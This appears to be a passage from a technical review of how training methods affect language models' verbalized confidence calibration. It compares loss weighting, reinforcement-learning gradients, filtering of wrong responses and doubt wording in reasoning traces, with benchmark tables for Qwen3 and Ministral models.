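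The weight of the stated confidence in the loss also matters. A long maths trace can have thousands of tokens and the stated confidence only a few, so the confidence has very little influence on training if every token counts equally. Training Qwen3-8B this way on both correct and incorrect responses lowered ECE only from 0.344 to 0.277 and reduced AUROC from 0.719 to 0.617. Giving the confidence half of the total weight lowered ECE to 0.169 and raised AUROC to 0.767.

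Xi and colleagues got most of their improvement without extra weight. Trace length may explain the difference, since factual questions usually need less reasoning than competition mathematics, but neither paper tests this.

### Why reinforcement learning moves stated confidence slowly

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* also explains why changing the loss to a reward can make low confidence harder to learn. Suppose a model states confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the expected reward for that value is uᵢ, and the average reward over all values is J. The gradient for the logit of value i, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, is

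πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

A value the model rarely states therefore receives almost no update, even if it would be a good one. With cross-entropy on a training example that states value i, the corresponding gradient is 1 − πᵢ, which is largest for rare values.

For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of samples and 0.30 in the other 1%. If the reward is minus the squared error, the gradient towards 0.30 is about 0.004. With cross-entropy on a trace with a confidence of 0.30, it is 0.99. Practical algorithms rescale their rewards, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the difference helps explain why a short supervised run can introduce confidence values that reinforcement learning seldom samples.

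In an extreme case, Xi and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B for both correctness and calibration for 437 steps, but its mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. They had tuned these runs only lightly, however. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, a similar reward lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on maths from 0.344 to 0.145, so reinforcement learning can reduce overconfidence when the reward includes calibration.

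### Putting wrong responses back

The same paper has the most direct test of the filter. It samples 50 responses per question and sets λ to 0.5. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 0.80 for a correct response and 0.30 for a wrong one. These targets average 0.60, which matches the solve rate. Dropping the wrong responses raises the average to 0.80, which is the inflation derived earlier.

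The researchers then balanced the data so that every target value appeared equally often. In the balanced set, all wrong responses have targets of 0.49 or less, and all correct ones have targets of 0.51 or more. A student that learns confidence only from correct responses is therefore never trained on a target below 0.51.

The trained versions of Qwen3-8B differed in which responses were used to teach reasoning and which were used to teach confidence. For every trained model in the table, the confidence tokens had half of the total weight in training. The figures are averages over eight maths benchmarks.

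| Reasoning learned from | Confidence learned from | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 |
| Correct responses | Correct responses | 59.9% | 0.170 | 0.776 |
| Correct responses | All responses | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 |
| All responses | All responses | 58.5% | 0.169 | 0.767 |

When the model learned reasoning only from correct responses, also excluding wrong responses from its confidence training raised ECE from 0.142 to 0.170. This supports the selection argument and is consistent with Xie and colleagues' use of wrong traces to teach a model to judge answers. But the effect is small compared with the improvement both versions showed over the starting model.

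Comparing the second and last rows is closer to comparing filtered with unfiltered trace training, because one row leaves out the wrong responses and the other uses them in full. Their calibration errors are nearly the same, at 0.170 and 0.169. Wrong responses helped only when the student learned to assess them without also learning to write them.

These results come from single runs, and the paper does not report using the same number of confidence examples in each. Leaving out the wrong responses removes half of these examples unless others replace them, so some of the 0.028 difference could come from having less data.

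The test also makes filtering look better than ordinary trace training would. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave fewer than 5% of its responses a confidence below 0.5. The confidence targets for correct responses were spread evenly from 0.51 to 1.00, with an average of about 0.76, so even the filtered data trained the model to be less confident than before. Ordinary filtered traces keep whatever confidence the source model expressed.

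The selection argument assumes that students pick up the general level of confidence in their training data. Its formula can't establish this, but results on easy questions support it. The balanced targets average exactly 0.50. After training with the best recipe in the table, Qwen3-8B still answered about 95% of GSM8K problems correctly, but it became badly underconfident on these easy problems, and its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. On MinervaMath, a harder set where the model had been very overconfident, the same training cut ECE from 0.477 to 0.174. If data with too little confidence for easy problems can make a model underconfident on them, data with too much confidence for hard problems could plausibly make it overconfident on those.

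### More correct answers at equal size

Another experiment by Xi and colleagues is closer to a controlled test of the filter. They trained Ministral-3-8B on probe-based confidence and compared four ways of choosing 10,000 traces from a larger set, each of which left a different share of correct answers in the training data. The table shows the ECE averaged over all four sets of factual questions and three training runs.

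| Correct answers in training data | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 61.8% | 0.105 | 0.815 |
| 65.5% | 0.112 | 0.813 |
| 66.2% | 0.118 | 0.807 |
| 70.0% | 0.123 | 0.808 |

Calibration error rises with the share of correct answers, as expected from the selection argument, while accuracy hardly changes. The evidence is modest because the share of correct answers varies by only eight percentage points, none of the sets is close to all correct, and the selection methods also changed the mix of question difficulty and probe scores. For Qwen3-14B, two of the same methods gave almost identical ECEs of 0.091 and 0.094.

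The effects of the filter and the wording are hard to separate in Ministral's data. The judge checked only whether a trace's text was consistent with its confidence, but it rejected uncertain traces much more often. Only about 19% of traces with a probe score below 0.2 passed. Uncertain traces tended to be long and to contain several conflicting confidence values, which disqualified them. The filter therefore left too many correct answers in the data, even though the judge did not check correctness.

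### Removing expressions of doubt

The most relevant training experiment on wording is Kim and colleagues' comparison of correct traces written with and without the solution in view. Both runs used the same filter and loss, so neither the filter nor the loss can explain why the results differed. Training on the traces written with the solution in view, which express few doubts, lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 and well beyond it.

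| Test | Starting model | Trained on traces with many doubts | Trained on traces with few doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

These figures measure accuracy, not calibration. The second student became much more overconfident if its confidence stayed the same or rose while its accuracy fell. But if it detected its own failures, its confidence could have fallen too.

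The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expressing doubt either, because the traces also differed in length. Those written without the solution averaged about 12,000 tokens, and those written with it about 2,000. In the 100-problem sample described earlier, showing the model the solution also made the traces seven times shorter, so doubt words fell only from 14.0 to 4.7 per thousand tokens. Most of the missing doubt words were therefore lost along with the surrounding text, which would have included real checks and alternative approaches.

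A model can express less doubt without becoming less accurate. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with GRPO, it used fewer doubt words and wrote shorter responses, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 stayed roughly the same. They conclude that the model had been expressing more doubt than it needed. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO slightly increased the number of doubt words, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.7% to 56.0%.

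A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that the words themselves can matter. They cut off failed maths traces from two Qwen3 base models partway through, then let the model continue either directly or after a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" Adding a phrase led to a correct answer for around 15% of the failed traces, even though it contained no information about what was wrong. When they cut the traces at 90% of their length, continuing without a phrase recovered almost none.

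All the traces in that experiment were failures, so it couldn't measure how often the same phrase would make a model abandon a correct answer. The doubts that reasoning models raise unprompted are often misplaced. In four such models, on average only 24.4% of the corrections triggered by doubt alone, with no visible error, came when the reasoning had gone wrong. The figure was 37.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 15.8% for Qwen3-14B. Such doubts can help a model find mistakes, but they usually aren't a sign of a wrong answer.

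The clearest evidence on how the content of traces affects calibration still comes from editing a model's traces without changing its weights. When Yoon and colleagues did this with R1-Distill, the results suggested that its better calibration came more from checking and exploring than from words like "maybe".

Xi and colleagues' results also suggest that a trace's wording is not a reliable guide to confidence. They fitted a simple classifier to a trace's length, number of hesitations, stated confidence and token probabilities. On TriviaQA, the dataset they fitted it on, the classifier had an ECE of 0.042 and a better AUROC than Qwen3-14B's own stated confidence. On the three other datasets, its ECE was 0.332 and its AUROC was slightly worse than that of the model's stated confidence. Their probe-taught student, trained on traces in which only the confidence numbers had been changed, did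 much better on those three datasets.
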